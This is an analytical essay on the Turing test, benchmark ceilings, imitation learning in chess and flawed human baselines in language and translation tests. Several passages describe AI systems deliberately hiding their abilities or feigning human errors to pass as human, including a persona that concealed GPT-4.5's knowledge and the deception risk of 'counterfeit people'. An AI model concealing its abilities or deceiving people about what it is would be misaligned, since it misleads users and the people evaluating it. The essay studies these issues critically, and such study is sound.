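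The comparison with flight holds for many individual tasks. A proof is valid or invalid, and a chess program wins or loses, whether or not it plays like a person. Hayes and Ford's fifth premise is true of these tasks, but it is harder to defend for intelligence as a whole. Someone has to decide which tasks count and how much weight each gets, and people have usually decided by thinking of what intelligent people can do.

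The comparison with aeroplanes also fails because most AI systems have to deal with people, whereas aeroplanes don't have to deal with birds. A program that suggests names for breakfast cereals needs to predict that customers will dislike "Flugblogs", so this part of human likeness is useful. But the program only has to predict people's reactions, not share them. If it predicted the average rating of each name exactly and didn't hide that it was a machine, it would have all the information about people it needed and would still fail the Turing test.

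Harnad (1992) uses the comparison with flight for the opposite purpose, to defend a stricter version of the test. He argues that designing a machine whose capacity to perform is completely indistinguishable from a person's is an empirical goal, like designing a plane that can fly, and he dismisses scores such as "70 per cent indistinguishable" as numerology. He says the machine would need a robot body as well as the ability to converse, because a pen pal that could only exchange text could not tell you the colour of a flower you had enclosed with its birthday letter.

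Harnad's plane has to fly, however, but it doesn't have to fly like a bird. The corresponding goal for AI is a machine that can do everything people can do. A machine that could do all this and also multiply ten-digit numbers instantly would have reached that goal, but an interrogator could still tell it from a person unless it hid how fast it could multiply.

### Turing's answer to the critics

Turing treated success in the game as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary when he answered the objection that a machine might think very differently from a person. French's islanders follow the same rule when they refuse to say that a machine that fails the seagull test cannot fly. A helicopter can therefore fail the seagull test without being a counterexample to it, and the same is true of a brilliant but inhuman machine that fails Turing's test.

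Hayes and Ford acknowledge that Turing did not offer his game as a definition of intelligence. The criticism that it is a bad definition applies to later writers, such as Matthew Ginsberg, whose 1993 textbook defined the field of AI as the attempt to build a system that can reliably pass the Turing test. By that definition, a program that found new drugs but could not hold a conversation would not be even a partial success.

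The argument for treating success in the imitation game as sufficient evidence of intelligence appeals to fairness. Jones and Bergen summarise Turing as suggesting that if people cannot tell a human from a machine, they have no grounds for calling the human intelligent and the machine not. This argument depends on how well the interrogator tries to tell them apart. According to Communications of the ACM, Sarah Dillon argued at the London meeting that passing proves only that a machine can imitate some of the intellectual operations of a human. On her view, passing supports a narrower conclusion than Turing's.

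The *Nature* commentary that cites GPT-4.5's win rate as evidence of human-level intelligence also relies on the difference between sufficient and necessary conditions. According to ZDNet Korea's summary, *튜링테스트는 통과했지만* (2026), the commentary argues that general intelligence does not have to be perfect, cover every ability, resemble human intelligence or surpass it. It adds that people would credit an alien with intelligence even if it had no body and communicated only by radio. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly argues that an error no person would make does not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. It also argues that an excellent result on an IQ test does not show that a system has broad abilities beyond that kind of task.

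Turing's answer meets the objection about definition, but it makes the game less useful for measuring progress, because the game cannot rank two machines that both pass or two that both fail. French wanted a test that would at least roughly reflect the differences in intelligence between spiders, sparrows, dogs, monkeys, children and adults, but the animals would all fail the Turing test equally.

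### Intelligence that depends on the observer

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot rejects the critics' assumption that an interrogator is an instrument, sometimes a faulty one, for detecting intelligence. She reads Turing as treating intelligence as *response-dependent*, which means that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how observers respond to it. Being funny is a familiar example, since a joke that would never amuse anyone under any conditions isn't funny.

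Proudfoot's evidence includes a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote there that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Proudfoot takes his criterion to be that a machine is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game.

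Michael Wheeler discusses Proudfoot's reading of Turing in *Deceptive Appearances* (2020). He agrees that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent, but he distinguishes two models of what this means. In the *transparency* model, observers' responses reveal the nature of the property. In the *reference-fixing* model, they only settle which property people are talking about, and observers may have yet to discover its nature. Wheeler argues that Proudfoot is committed to the transparency model, that Turing's account fits the reference-fixing model, and that this is fortunate for Turing because the transparency model is harder to defend for intelligence. His paper appeared in the same journal issue as Hernández-Orallo's, which Damassino and Novelli (2020) introduced with the editorial *Rethinking, Reworking and Revolutionising the Turing Test*.

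The two models differ on whether human judgement sets a ceiling. Heat is a standard example of reference-fixing. People first identified it by how things feel, and physicists later found that it is the motion of particles. A thermometer can distinguish between two furnaces that are both far too hot to touch. If intelligence is like heat, the ceiling is a limit of the observers rather than of intelligence. Human judgement identifies the clear cases, and researchers can look for a measure that detects differences people can't.

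If intelligence is more like being funny, then two machines that seem equally intelligent to average interrogators under the best conditions are equally intelligent, and there is nothing further to measure. The ceiling would then be part of the concept rather than a flaw in the test. But suppose one machine can prove difficult theorems, while the other produces convincing nonsense that only a specialist could recognise. An average interrogator might rate them equally, though it is hard to believe that they are equally intelligent.

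Neither model removes the ceiling from the three-party test. Proudfoot's criterion is whether a machine appears *intelligent*, but interrogators have to say which witness appears *human*, and a witness can seem one without seeming the other. In Jones and Bergen's games, a lack of knowledge could make a witness seem human. Conversely, Hayes and Ford report that some judges in the Loebner competition, a contest based on the Turing test, mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs. Even if observers could not be wrong about what seems intelligent, a score for seeming human would still be highest when a machine behaves as people do. If interrogators rated intelligence instead, a machine could score higher than any person, up to the limit of what the interrogators could recognise.

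Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, proposes a test that comes closer to this. As the Arabic news site Elaph (2026) describes it in *معركة خاسرة* ("A Losing Battle"), researchers would place an AI system in an existing community, such as an online group of mathematicians, without telling the members, and question them after some time. A system could earn respect in such a group with a good proof, which would count for little in casual conversation. The researchers would still be concealing that the system is an AI, but it would no longer gain by pretending to know less mathematics than it does.

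### Imitation as a target for research

A poor definition can still be a useful target if researchers learn a lot by aiming at it. Hayes and Ford think this one misdirects them because it rewards skill at the game itself. They call the ideal contestant "an artificial con artist". To win, a machine has to make a good impression, watch for anything that might give it away, and conceal whatever it does better than a person. The winner of one Loebner competition sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced to correct it at human typing speed.

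Programmers can also improve a chatbot's chances of passing as human by having it evade questions, without giving it more knowledge. Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reprints a conversation with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian boy. When asked how many legs a camel has, it answered something between two and four, perhaps three, and added a smiley. It later gave the same answer for an ant.

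What it takes to pass an imitation test also changes with each discovery about how people speak, because the judge and the imitator both have more to learn. Hayes and Ford cite the linguist Robin Lakoff's finding that American women used a wider range of colour words than men did and were more likely to distinguish crimson from scarlet. A well-read judge in Turing's original game would look for this difference, so a man pretending to be a woman would have to know about it too. This may be welcome to a researcher who studies human conversation, but it distracts one who wants to build a better translator.

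Hayes and Ford complain that the game cannot measure partial success, because a man who failed to seem feminine in a tenth of what he said would almost always lose. This needs qualifying, since Jones and Bergen's win rates show that graded scores are possible, although ELIZA and GPT-4o scored almost the same. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* makes the complaint better when it says that the test gives no indication of what a partial success would mean.

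Hayes and Ford also predicted that combining the useful techniques of AI would not produce a machine that could pass the imitation game. The result, they wrote, would be far too good at some things and far too bad at others, although engineers could disguise its inhuman talents. They were about half right. GPT-4.5 did need a disguise, but only a persona, and it is a general-purpose model that nobody built for the game. Passing therefore took much less special effort than they expected, and may have distracted fewer engineers than they feared.

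Jones and Bergen defend the game as a research tool on different grounds. Most tests of AI use a fixed list of questions on a narrow subject, and a model may do well because it saw the answers in training or found a shortcut. A human interrogator can ask anything and follow up on a weak answer. This is an advantage, but it comes from the interrogator's freedom to ask questions, not from requiring the machine to seem human. An examiner who knew it was a machine could question it just as freely and mark its answers for accuracy.

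### Standing in for a person

Jones and Bergen mainly defend the test as a measure of *substitutability*, meaning whether a system can stand in for a real person without the other party noticing. This defence does not depend on the test measuring intelligence. A system that can do this might take over work that consists of short conversations. It could also deceive people for criminal or political purposes.

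Whether a machine can pass for a person is a weak guide to whether it can replace a worker, for two reasons. First, a machine can usually replace a worker even if people know it is a machine, as bank customers do when they use a cash machine. Second, a machine that seems human may still be bad at the job. GPT-4.5's persona concealed much of what the model knew, which would be a fault in a pharmacist or a tax adviser. An employer would learn more by counting how many customers' problems the machine solved.

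Substitutability is a better measure of the danger of deception, because a fraudster does need to go unnoticed. The ceiling hardly matters for this purpose, because once people can't tell the difference, they can't protect themselves by paying attention, however perfect the imitation becomes. The test does need to resemble the deception, though. A five-minute conversation between strangers is quite close to some frauds, but Jones and Bergen suggest that longer tests would better show how a model might perform in a prolonged deception.

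Researchers can measure how well machines pass for human without wanting them to succeed. The Week's *AI has passed the Turing test* (2026) reported that Jones himself called the test a "game about lying for the models". He and Bergen take the term "counterfeit people" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who compared machines that pass for human to forged money. Forged notes make people trust real ones less, and conversations with undetected machines might similarly reduce the value of talking to real people. Whoever controls the machines would also gain influence over the people who talk to them.

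Machines can affect people by seeming human even when nobody is deceived. *From Imitation to Insight*, by Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, reports on a conference at King's College, Cambridge, called "Next Turing Tests", and stresses that designers choose to give machines a human-like manner. Speakers worried about dependence on friendly systems, the safety of teenagers, and the distress users may feel when a company ends a service they have become attached to. They also mentioned relief from loneliness and help with learning, though the paper describes the evidence for these benefits as mixed and often based on users' own reports. These concerns support caution about human likeness, because the harms have not been systematically weighed against the benefits.

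### Replacing people or working with them

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson makes a different social argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022). If a machine does the same work as a person, the employer can manage without the person, who loses bargaining power, and more of the income goes to the machine's owner. Workers keep their bargaining power when a machine helps them do something that neither could do alone, because the employer still needs them and they can insist on a share of the gains. Brynjolfsson thinks that engineers, companies and governments have too much incentive to replace workers and too little to extend what they can do, though he does not oppose all automation.

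To show the limits of replacing human labour, he imagines an inventor in ancient Greece who built machines to do every job of the time, such as making pots and weaving cloth. Nobody would have needed to work, but there would still have been no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from things that nobody could do before. Hayes and Ford had similarly written in 1995 that machines should amplify people's thinking as hydraulic power amplifies their muscles.

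Brynjolfsson's argument is about replacing people, and a machine can do that without resembling them, as the power loom did with weavers. He uses "human-like" to describe machines that match human abilities, whereas GPT-4.5's persona was human-like in manner. A machine without a human-like manner could take more jobs than a machine with one. Researchers could therefore abandon the Turing test completely and still fall into the trap he describes.

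In their position paper *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) criticise every test that compares a machine working alone with a person working alone, including tests with objectively correct answers. Researchers compete for high scores on such tests, so they may end up designing replacements for people even if nobody intended it. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how well people and machines do together, though they would keep tests of machines alone where these matter, as in self-driving cars.

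A system can improve on one of the two kinds of score while getting worse on the other. Kulveit and colleagues cite research showing that a more accurate AI can make a team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when it will be wrong. How people use a system also matters. In a study of creative work they describe, non-experts came closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts. Experts did worse when the model wrote the draft, because they stayed too close to it. Other researchers found that adding an AI to a team often reduced trust and communication.

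As a first experiment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest having programmers fix real bugs in publicly available software. Some would work alone, some would work with an AI simultaneously, and some would take turns with it. The AI would also work alone. Researchers would count the bugs fixed, check the quality of the code, and test the programmers without help before and after to see whether they had learned anything.

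If people alone fix 40 faults out of 100, the AI alone fixes 60, and the two together fix 75, then the AI adds 35 to what people can do, and people add 15 to what the AI can do. This measure has no ceiling at human level, because the team can outperform both. But if a later AI fixes 95 alone and the team only 90, the same measure shows that people are making the result worse. Team scores therefore do not guarantee that people will remain useful. Keeping them involved would then need another justification, such as what they learn, whether they can notice serious mistakes, or whether they should have the final say.

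*The next Turing tests*, the *Science* article of August 2026 by Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues, considers some of these other outcomes. According to CHIA's summary, it covers whether working with AI empowers people in the long run or makes them rely on it too much and lose their skills, and whether a particular use of AI benefits society as a whole. Europa Press' *El futuro de la IA* (2026) adds that the researchers propose simulating different scenarios in test environments before a system goes into use, to estimate its benefits and risks.

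Benefit to society can keep increasing after a system passes human level, but it is much harder to measure than a win rate, and people disagree about what should count. It can also differ from the benefit to each user. A program that writes excellent job applications helps the first applicant who uses it. If everyone uses it, employers can no longer learn much from the applications, because all of them are excellent. An experiment that compared one applicant's chances with and without the program would show a clear improvement, even though applicants as a group had gained nothing.

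## Whether an imitator can do better than the people it imitates

The argument that tests of likeness have a ceiling is about what a score can measure, and it does not show that a machine can do no more than people can. Language models might still have a ceiling of that second kind, because engineers train them largely on text that people wrote, and a machine that learns only from people may be limited to what people can do. Either ceiling can exist without the other. A machine that hides its skill at arithmetic in Turing's game can do more than the test shows. A program that copies a weak chess player move for move can play no better than that player, although a chess rating, which rises when a player wins, would show any improvement.

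### Predicting people and imitating them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that training on human text keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level. In the main stage of its training, a language model such as GPT-4 goes through a text and, at each point, gives a probability to every word that might come next. Training then adjusts the model to give the actual next word a higher probability.

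One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The writer of the list can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. The predictor has to work out the factors from 8,633. If it can't, it might give each of the 24 primes that could be the smaller factor, including 89, an equal probability of about 4 per cent. A predictor that can factor the number gives 89 nearly 100 per cent. With very large primes, the multiplication is still easy for a computer, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to reverse it.

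Yudkowsky contrasts predictors with generative adversarial networks, in which the generator only has to produce a line that looks real. The generator can choose the primes first, as the writer did. The ideal result is the same for a predictor, which does best when its probabilities match the true frequencies, but reaching it requires an ability the writer never needed.

Ordinary text can be just as hard to predict. A model has to predict results that scientists learned by running an experiment. A person may spend an hour on a rap lyric that the model has to predict word by word, with a fixed amount of computation for each. A person can make up nonsense words without effort, but a model would need extraordinarily detailed information about that person to give the next one a probability of even 20 per cent.

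The same is true of mistakes. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who plays a real person and guesses which errors that person would make. She reproduces those errors in her performance but need not be equally prone to them herself. GPT-4.5's persona likewise made the model appear to know less than it did.

### What training demands and what a model learns

None of this shows that a model acquires the abilities that perfect prediction would require. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT will not factor large numbers, and that GPT-4 was still less intelligent than a person in many ways. Lists of primes are rare, so learning to factor would barely improve a model's average score. Training might well use the model's limited capacity for grammar and common facts instead.

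Reviewers on LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, raised related objections. One accepted that the training task is prediction but pointed out that the title is a claim about the finished models, which the post hardly defends. The same reviewer thought the question was losing practical relevance, since developers now also train models on machine-written data and on ratings of the models' answers. A defender of the post conceded that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to the score a particular system will reach. This defender read the post as rebutting only the claim that GPTs must stop at human level *because* people wrote the data.

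A trained model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word from its own predictions, which is why one commenter on the post preferred to call it a simulator. If it draws words in the same proportions as people use them, its writing will on average be about as good as theirs. Making it better than theirs takes a further step, such as averaging out people's errors, which doesn't require any individual to be exceptional.

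### A majority of fallible advisers

Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, so one adviser's mistake makes the others no more likely to be wrong. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3 per cent. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 44.1 per cent. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time, more often than any single adviser.

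If the advisers all went to the same school and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. In a more realistic, intermediate case, 20 per cent of the questions contain a trap that catches every adviser, and each adviser is independently right 87.5 per cent of the time on the rest, so each is still right 70 per cent of the time overall.

| Advisers | Independent errors | Shared traps in 20% of questions | Identical errors |
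|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% | 70% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% | 70% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.9% | 70% |

If the advisers' errors are independent, adding enough advisers brings the majority's accuracy as close to 100 per cent as one likes. The majority cannot pass 80 per cent with the shared traps, because voting cannot correct an error that everyone makes. Voting lowers accuracy if the advisers are usually wrong. When three independent advisers are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 35.2 per cent of the time.

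An imitator can produce the result of such a vote without anyone programming it to. When a model learns from many advisers with independent errors, 70 per cent of the answers it learns from are right. If it answers in the same proportions, it is also right 70 per cent of the time. If it instead always gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, it gives the majority's answer.

Engineers control this with a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature T, the model usually raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent become about 84 and 16, and at 0.25 they become about 97 and 3. At temperatures close to zero, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer.

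### Chess models trained on weak players

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect mathematically and in chess. It defines transcendence as a model doing better than the best of the experts who produced its training data. In the basic setting, every expert contributes equally to every kind of question, and the model learns the mixture of their answers perfectly. At a temperature of 1, the model cannot beat the best expert, because its average score is the average of theirs. If one expert scores 80 and another 60, the model averages 70.

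They proved that a low enough temperature produces transcendence whenever the model's most likely answer is better, on average, than the best expert's. This can happen with only one expert, if he knows the right answers but sometimes picks at random. It can also happen when experts have different specialities. If one player understands openings, another understands endings, and each moves at random elsewhere, the most common move is a good one in both parts of the game.

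The researchers trained separate models on 2023 games from Lichess, a free chess website, by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. They gave the models each game only as a string of text, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The researchers had rated these levels by having them play other programs on Lichess. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

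At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both performed at around 1500. At higher temperatures, such as 1, they did not outperform the players they were trained on. The result for the 1000 model is more striking, because it was trained only on some of the weakest players on Lichess but played at roughly the average level. In 2020, the average rating on the site was 1525, and only about 5 per cent of players were rated below 1000.

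The gain came mostly from a few important moves. For 100 games played by the model trained on the weakest players, the researchers used Stockfish to estimate how much the low temperature improved the model's chance of winning at each move. The average improvement was about 2 percentage points, but in some positions it was more than 5. We would expect this if weak players often play sensibly and then blunder, with different players blundering in different positions.

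The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, and found that the stronger players' moves varied less in common positions. They could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. The two successful models also stopped near 1500, so perhaps a small model playing without seeing the board could not get much further in any case.

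Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also lowered the temperature of language models answering questions about Wikipedia passages, and the answers improved. That experiment compared the models with themselves at other temperatures, not with the people who wrote their training text. They claim to have shown only that a model can remove errors, not that it can find solutions beyond any human expert.

Later in 2024, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested a similar approach with much stronger players in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. Their program, Allie, learned from 91 million Lichess games by people of all levels. One version always played the move it predicted was most likely for a player rated 2500, a level that only about one Lichess player in 250 reaches. It still lost 75 per cent of its games against people rated above 2400, so choosing the most likely move was not enough to equal the strongest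 people in the data.

Another version of Allie did match them, performing at 2528 against opponents rated 2500. It used Allie's own predictions of moves and results to look ahead at possible continuations, and spent longer on positions where it predicted that a person would think for longer. It had learned only from human games, but looking ahead let it catch mistakes it would have made by playing its first choice. Search can therefore help where voting doesn't, although in this experiment the program did not clearly surpass strong players.

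### Likeness and strength as separate scores

In chess, researchers can measure a program's strength by its results, and its similarity to people by how often it chooses the move a person made in the same position. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) applied the second measure to the moves of players rated from 1100 to 1900, leaving out opening moves and moves made in a rush. Versions of Stockfish matched between 33 and 41 per cent of the human moves. Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46 per cent.

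Limiting a chess engine's search makes it play worse but hardly more like a person, because it doesn't make the mistakes that people make. Stockfish's best score for predicting people's moves was 39 per cent when it looked one step ahead and 41 per cent when it looked fifteen ahead, although the second version is far stronger. The strongest versions of Stockfish predicted even weak players' moves better than the weaker versions did.

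The same researchers built Maia by training nine models on human games, one for each band of 100 rating points. At best, the models predicted almost 53 per cent of moves. Each was most accurate on players close to the level it had learned from, usually one band higher, which fits the idea that a group's most likely move is slightly better than the group's play. Letting Maia look ahead, the standard way to make a chess program stronger, reduced the accuracy of its predictions by 5 to 10 percentage points.

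In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced the nine models with one that takes the players' ratings as an input. On their test games, the deepest-searching Stockfish they tried matched 37 per cent of the weakest group's moves and 45 per cent of the strongest group's. A strong engine thus plays more like a strong player than a weak one, but Maia-2 still predicted the strongest group's moves better, matching 54 per cent.

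Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, then introduced Maia-3 and gave results for several systems on the same 884,049 positions.

| System | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia (model nearest the player's rating) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Monroe and colleagues also trained the same basic design on games that Leela had played against itself. The resulting model made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, and Leela then beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The training data therefore largely determine whether a model with this design plays like people or better than them.

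No program could predict every move, because players with the same rating choose differently. Some of the moves a program misses reflect individual habits. According to *Matilda* (2026), researchers have improved Maia's accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points by adjusting it to a single player, but they needed at least 5,000 of that player's games.

Move prediction also differs from a strict test of likeness, because the highest score goes to a program that always picks the most common move. Suppose that 60 per cent of players choose one move in a position and 40 per cent choose another. A program that always picks the first matches a randomly chosen player 60 per cent of the time. A perfect imitator, which picks each move as often as people do, matches only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always picking the most common move can also make a program stronger than the people it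 predicts.

### A strong player in a weak player's part

Maia-2 offers a way to test Yudkowsky's point about the actress, because the same model can play as a beginner or as an expert. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which the model blundered at a low rating setting but found the best move at a high one. They asked whether the low setting removed the model's knowledge of the position or only changed how it used that knowledge.

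Researchers trained simple classifiers to read 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece is under threat, from the internal activity of the chess model Maia-2. The classifiers were about 96 per cent accurate, and the model's skill setting made almost no difference to their accuracy. When Maia-2 played as a beginner and left a piece undefended, its internal activity usually still contained the information that the piece was in danger.

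Next they retrained only the model's last layer, which turns this internal activity into a choice of move. They did this separately for each of 71 kinds of fact. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves on new positions of the same kind rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. It still reached 80 per cent when they trained the new layer only on the model's activity at the highest rating setting, so most of the gain did not depend on training the layer to correct a beginner's play.

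Maia-2 could already solve these positions at a higher setting, so the figures do not describe its play in general. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way, or that Maia-2 deliberately conceals anything. But the actress is a good comparison for this model, at least, because accurately imitating a beginner's moves does not show that the imitator has only a beginner's knowledge.

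### When a better move counts as an error

Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, improved on Maia-3 by telling their model how much time the players had left. Under Maia-3's own test conditions, on games from May 2026, their model scored slightly higher, with 57.88 per cent against 57.46. The lead grew when they included very fast games and moves made in a rush, with 56.79 per cent against 55.45. For players with less than a twentieth of their time left, the lead was almost 5 percentage points.

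They also compared two smaller models that were nearly identical, except that only one was given the time on the clock. People play much worse when they are short of time. In those positions they blundered on 11.6 per cent of moves, the model with the clock on 11.4 per cent, and the model without it on only 9.5 per cent. Fewer blunders would be an advantage in a tournament, but Dziwniel and Lu count this as a fault because they want a program that plays like a person. They have not yet tested whether human opponents notice the difference.

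Suppose that in some position 45 per cent of players find the winning move and the rest make many different mistakes. A model that always chooses the most common move will win from there every time, while the players it learned from win less than half the time. It also gets the highest possible score for predicting their moves. Under a strict test of likeness, however, its behaviour differs from theirs by a distance of 0.55, and the best possible judge could tell it from a player 77.5 per cent of the time after seeing a single move.

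In another position, 60 per cent of players take a pawn that turns out to be a trap, and only 10 per cent see the winning move. Voting doesn't help, because most players make the same mistake. A program that finds the win, perhaps by looking ahead, matches the human move 10 per cent of the time, while one that falls into the trap matches it 60 per cent of the time. The better program has surpassed most of the people it learned from, but a test of how closely it imitates them counts its winning move as an error.

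## When people mark correctness and quality

If a chess test is meant to measure how well a program predicts people's moves, it makes sense to count a better move as an error. A program that identifies birds in photographs can also be marked wrong for a correct answer, but only because the people who labelled the photographs made mistakes. A few such mistakes can give the worse of two programs the higher score.

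### Scores against a faulty answer key

Suppose a test has 100 photographs of birds, and the labellers named the wrong species for 4 of them. A program that names every bird correctly scores 96 out of 100, because its answers differ from the labels on those 4.

A second program misidentifies the bird in one of the 96 correctly labelled photographs. Of the 4 mislabelled ones, it repeats the labellers' mistake on three and gets the fourth right. It agrees with the labels on 95 + 3 photographs, so it scores 98.

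| Program | Agrees with the labels | Names the right species |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 96 | 100 |
| Repeats three label errors | 98 | 96 |

The test ranks the two programs in the wrong order. If the testers took the answers from a DNA test instead, as Hernández-Orallo suggests, the right-hand column would be the score and the flawless program would rank first.

More generally, let *e* be the share of labels that are wrong, *a* a program's accuracy on the correctly labelled items, and *r* the share of label errors that it repeats. Then

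score = *a*(1 − *e*) + *re*.

A flawless program has *a* = 1 and *r* = 0, so it scores 1 − *e*. Any program that scores higher must repeat some of the errors.

A program can learn to reproduce labellers' errors only if the errors have a pattern. If labellers regularly confuse two similar warblers, and the same people labelled the training photographs, the program may learn to confuse them too. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. They also found that larger models reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones did, and that smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones after the labels were corrected.

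Some scores above the human line are still meaningful. If several people label each photograph and the majority decides, the labels may be more accurate than any one of them, as with the fallible advisers. If a program agrees with the panel more often than the average person does, it may well be better than that person at naming birds. The score becomes misleading when the program's errors are about as rare as the panel's.

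### Superhuman scores in language tests

Similar problems affected tests of programs' natural language understanding (NLU). *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined claims that programs had overtaken people on these tests. On SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks, the best programs beat the human baseline on six.

Some of the official answers were plainly wrong, so a careful reader would lose points for answering correctly. According to one passage, shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer was that washing your hair with it is bad. Another question asked what affects an object's motion, and the key listed "Mass of the object" as correct but "The object's mass" as incorrect.

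A program can gain points without reading carefully. In one kind of task, it has to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. Some programs did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence, because they had learned the item writers' tendency to use negative words when writing contradictions.

The human baselines were also unreliable. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only 100 questions, which in one case was 3 per cent of the test, while the programs answered all of them. Workers on one task earned $3.60 an hour. In an early version of SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the researchers scored one worker's answer to each question against the other workers' answers, which they treated as correct. The human score therefore measured how well the workers agreed, and probably understated how well people can read.

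Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that the programs were superhuman, but that the tests couldn't show that people were still better either. The programs they discussed are long out of date, but their criticism of the tests still applies, and a much better program would lose the same points over the shower gel.

### Translating sentences and whole articles

A text can have many good translations, so testers usually ask people to judge them instead of checking them against an answer key. A team at Microsoft announced that its system had reached parity with professional translators on Chinese news. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people gave to machine and human translations. It warned that parity didn't mean the translations were free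 of errors, or that the result would hold for other languages or subjects.

As with synthetic voices, a test that can't detect small differences makes this kind of parity easier to reach. The Microsoft judges had rated one sentence at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, showed translations from the same study to professional translators, both as single sentences and as whole articles averaging about eight sentences. Some judges saw the Chinese text and chose the translation that better expressed its meaning. Others saw only the two English versions and chose the better English.

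| What judges compared | Human translation preferred, ties left out |
|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 of 189 (46%) |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| English, single sentences | 106 of 172 (62%) |
| English, whole articles | 99 of 143 (69%) |

Only the first result is consistent with parity. Professional judges also found no difference in meaning when they saw isolated sentences, but they preferred the human translations when they could read whole articles.

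The machine had translated each sentence separately, and some of its mistakes were visible only when its sentences were compared. One article described an app for getting badly parked cars moved. The human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine gave it three different names, including "Twitter Move Car". A judge who sees only one of those sentences may have no reason to object to the name in it.

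Judges often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was between 0.13 and 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The conclusion therefore depends on the totals rather than on any single verdict. When judges compared the meaning of whole articles, their preference for human translations was significant but not overwhelming.

Another critique, *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), raised concerns about the judges' skill, the missing context and the language in which the source text was first written. Some Chinese articles in translation tests are themselves translations from English. The "human translation" back into English may then be the original article, so judges are comparing the machine's translation with the author's own text. Läubli and colleagues avoided this by using only articles originally written in Chinese.

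People can also lose points for differing from other people. At a 2019 translation competition, judges scored German-to-English translations by comparing them with one person's translation. The organisers used a second person's translation to test human performance. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) points out that judges may have marked the second translation down for departing from the first, which could have helped the best machine reach parity. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) advises testers to use professional judges, whole documents and source texts that are not themselves translations.

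Machine translation has improved greatly since then, and standard tests no longer separate the best systems well. In 2020 Hernández-Orallo wondered whether people could still find easy texts that computers translate wrongly. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can. Contributors from 177 institutions supplied 3,456 examples in 109 languages, though they needed ten attempts on average for each one that qualified.

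One example is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses. The contributor added a rule that the word must not imply that the nurses are women. A language model checks each translation against such rules, and the translation must satisfy all of them.

On a selection of 911 examples, the best system passed about 42 per cent and the human translations nearly 100 per cent. An example qualified only if the contributor's own translation passed and most of the machines failed, so the human score was bound to be high, and the gap doesn't show that people are more than twice as good at translating. The result does show that these systems still make mistakes a competent translator can avoid, which a tie on an ordinary test would not reveal.

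### Programs that agree with the judges better than people do

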